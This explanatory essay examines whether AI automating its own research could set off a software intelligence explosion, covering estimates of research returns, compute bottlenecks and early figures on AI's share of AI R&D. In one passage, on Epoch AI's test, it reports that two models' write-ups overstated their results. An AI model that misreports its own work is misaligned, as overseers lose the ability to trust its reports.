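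Some kinds of software improve much faster than others. For image recognition, the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. For translation, it halved every four to six months. For language models, it halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021. Eth and Davidson use a halving time of six months for both training and running, roughly midway between the two language-model figures.

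A survey of algorithms outside AI found that, on large problems, nearly half of the algorithm families had hardly improved in decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. This variation suggests that if AI research moved to a very different approach, its software might not keep improving at the pace of recent language models.

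Eth and Davidson conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden later adjusted for progress that efficiency figures don't measure and for other complications. Forethought gives their estimate of r as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by published papers. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9, are the ones Chan and colleagues cite. Only the 90% range for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1.

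| What researchers measured | Central estimate of r | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| American economy, Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | – |
| Stockfish chess program, Erdil and colleagues | about 0.8 | – |
| AI software, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Three fields of AI, Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 across the three |
| Computer chips | about 5 | – |

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting papers on language misses ideas that came from elsewhere. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections", which owe a lot to work on computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software improvement, so they had to assume steady progress.

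Chan and colleagues add that the number of chips was growing rapidly throughout the period. Some software improvements help only when there is plenty of computing power. The transformer, for example, brings large gains at a large scale but fairly small ones at a small scale. Estimates from this period may therefore include software gains that would not have happened on a fixed stock of chips, which would make r look too high. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r look too low.

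The estimates are also mostly based on the compute needed to train an AI, while the takeoff model depends on how many artificial researchers a company can run, and therefore on the compute needed to run each one. More efficient training can instead produce a more capable AI, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to work out how quickly research might accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does at the recent pace of software progress, research is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

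A λ of 1.40 is strange, though, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their immediate output by about 2.6, when the usual worry is that they duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and β were proportionally lower, r would still be about 1.39, but each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years. The data hardly constrain λ and β separately, so they give no reason to prefer either answer.

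### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. A million artificial researchers sharing today's chips would have very few each.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter with a second estimate, which treats OpenAI's research effort from 2022 to 2025 as a combination of staff and compute. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, and the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight because about two-thirds of the money went on it. These figures put r at about 0.96.

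That is the return when staff and chips grow together. If only the staff grow, the return is much lower, because in this model

research effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

Eight times as many researchers on the same chips produce only twice as much research. Every estimate of r in the software-only case therefore falls by a factor of three. Even the highest central estimate, 1.9, becomes about 0.6, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

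This formula still lets researchers make up for missing chips, if there are enough of them. Economists often assume that one input can only partly replace another. A common formula for that case is

research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ (rho) is negative and compute stays at its present level, research effort cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's effort, however many researchers join. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2, which limits the speed-up to about 30 times even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. The limit is twofold with a ρ of −1 and about a thousandfold with a ρ of −0.1.

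A ceiling of this kind still allows a very fast takeoff, though it rules out endless acceleration unless ideas get easier to find as AI improves. If ideas got no harder to find, research 30 times as fast would complete ten doublings in two months instead of the usual six months each. Ideas would get harder to find, so progress would slow after the initial jump, but the jump could still be large.

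One reply to the objection is that better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for artificial researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many artificial researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever ρ is, and r goes back to being λ/β.

Whether this reply works depends on how large the experiments have to be. Suppose researchers can trust an idea only after testing it at 1% of the scale of the company's largest model. When software becomes twice as efficient, the company trains a largest model with twice the effective scale. The tests must then double in effective scale too, so the company can run no more of them than before.

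Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily researchers can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the basic version of their model, researchers could readily replace compute, but in the version that allowed for the growing size of the leading models, they could hardly replace it at all. The sample is small, with four companies over eleven years, and the companies were buying chips and hiring people at the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effects.

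Chan and colleagues think the question is open. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, and artificial researchers might get better at this, choose experiments more carefully, or find improvements that don't need testing. But a small test would have underestimated how useful the transformer is. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the question with experiments, such as giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

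Another reply is that AI could improve the chips as well. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the simplest case, where AI does all the research and both better software and better chips increase its workforce, the returns from software and chips are added together. If r were 0.6 for each, neither would be enough alone, but their sum of 1.2 would be.

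In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and only 5% of tasks elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. They find that tasks AI can't yet do don't necessarily prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough. This wider feedback loop would still be slower than a software-only one, because new chips have to be manufactured.

### Near r = 1, the starting speed matters as much as the shape

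Suppose AI takes over all software research, and the first doubling of efficiency after that takes six months. The table shows how long a series of doublings takes if λ is slightly above β, equal to it, or slightly below it. If β is 0.5, the three columns correspond to an r of 1.2, 1 and 0.8, all well within the ranges researchers give.

| Number of doublings | λ above β by 0.1 | λ equal to β | λ below β by 0.1 |
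|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (about a thousandfold) | 45 months | 60 months | 84 months |
| 20 (about a millionfold) | 67 months | 120 months | 251 months |
| 40 (about a trillionfold) | 84 months | 240 months | 1,254 months |

Growth is hyperbolic in the first column and would reach infinity after about 90 months. It is exponential in the second column and slower than exponential in the third. Yet the first thousandfold gain takes between four and seven years in all three.

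Halving the length of the first doubling halves every number in the table. A process that starts with a three-month doubling and then slows down, as in the third column, makes its first thousandfold gain in 42 months, sooner than the hyperbolic process that starts with a six-month doubling. Predicting whether a thousandfold gain will take three years or seven therefore requires knowing the starting speed at least as well as r.

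The shape of the growth curve matters more later on. Forethought very roughly estimates that AI software could become a trillion times as efficient before reaching physical limits. The hyperbolic process would achieve that gain in seven years, while the slowing one would take more than a century. Both figures assume that λ and β stay constant throughout, which is a strong assumption.

The starting speed is very uncertain because full automation could greatly enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are short pieces of text that language models read and write). In one test, models used about half a million tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. If future systems could match top researchers using the same number of tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million such researchers,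 give or take a factor of ten.

Suppose a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million. Research would become about 16 times as fast if λ were 0.3, and about 250 times as fast if λ were 0.6. A fixed supply of chips might keep the gain well below either figure. This one-time jump in speed would happen even if r were below 1, and it could matter more to the people living through it than whether later doublings took more or less time.

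Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives another reason to distrust the larger figure. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. A company with 20 million researchers could easily run out of separate tasks for them while they waited for the same training run to finish. According to the article, automating research would probably still lead to explosive growth, but the usual evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

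### What AI already contributes to AI research

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much research AI does. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October without help, up from 23% in March, where task length is the time a person would need. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Chan and colleagues cite an even steeper rise at Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

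A share like this can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep doubling, and its growth rate is a poor guide to the growth rate of AI progress. To see how the share affects speed, suppose AI does its part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace.

| Share of the work AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 46% | 1.9 times |
| 79% | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
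| 99% | 100 times |

If the share rises steadily, the speed of research rises slowly at first and then very steeply. The growth rate would rise because people were leaving the process, whatever the value of r, and on a chart this would look like an intelligence explosion. Once people had left, this source of acceleration would be gone, and r would determine whether research kept accelerating or slowed down.

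OpenAI's figures therefore show that automation is advancing, which can produce a large one-time speed-up, but they include no estimate of r. They also cover tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. If researchers learned which tasks suit the agents, the success rate would rise even if the agents didn't improve. If researchers gave them harder tasks, the success rate would understate the agents' improvement.

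The last few per cent of the work may also be the hardest to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They had also already been exposed to it, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

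Epoch's test is closer to measuring what self-improvement needs than the share of short tasks AI can do. If AI can do everything except find good ideas, research can move only as fast as people find them. But the test used one problem and compared models with people at a single time. It is evidence that AI could not yet replace the researchers who invent it, but it can't show either a one-time speed-up in research or a rising rate of progress.

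The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, nevertheless moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

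Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. METR's finding that Anthropic's models had recently improved about twice as fast as before is similar evidence. A doubled pace is a one-time speed-up unless the pace keeps rising. It corresponds to a multiplication factor of only 0.5, well below the 1 at which AI could sustain progress alone. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that the gains are still too small to start an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

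A series of such estimates would be more informative than a single one. But if the speed-up rose from twofold to fourfold to eightfold while AI's share of the work was also rising, automation alone could explain the increase. The clearest evidence that r is above 1 would be research that kept getting faster on the same chips after AI was doing nearly all of the work.
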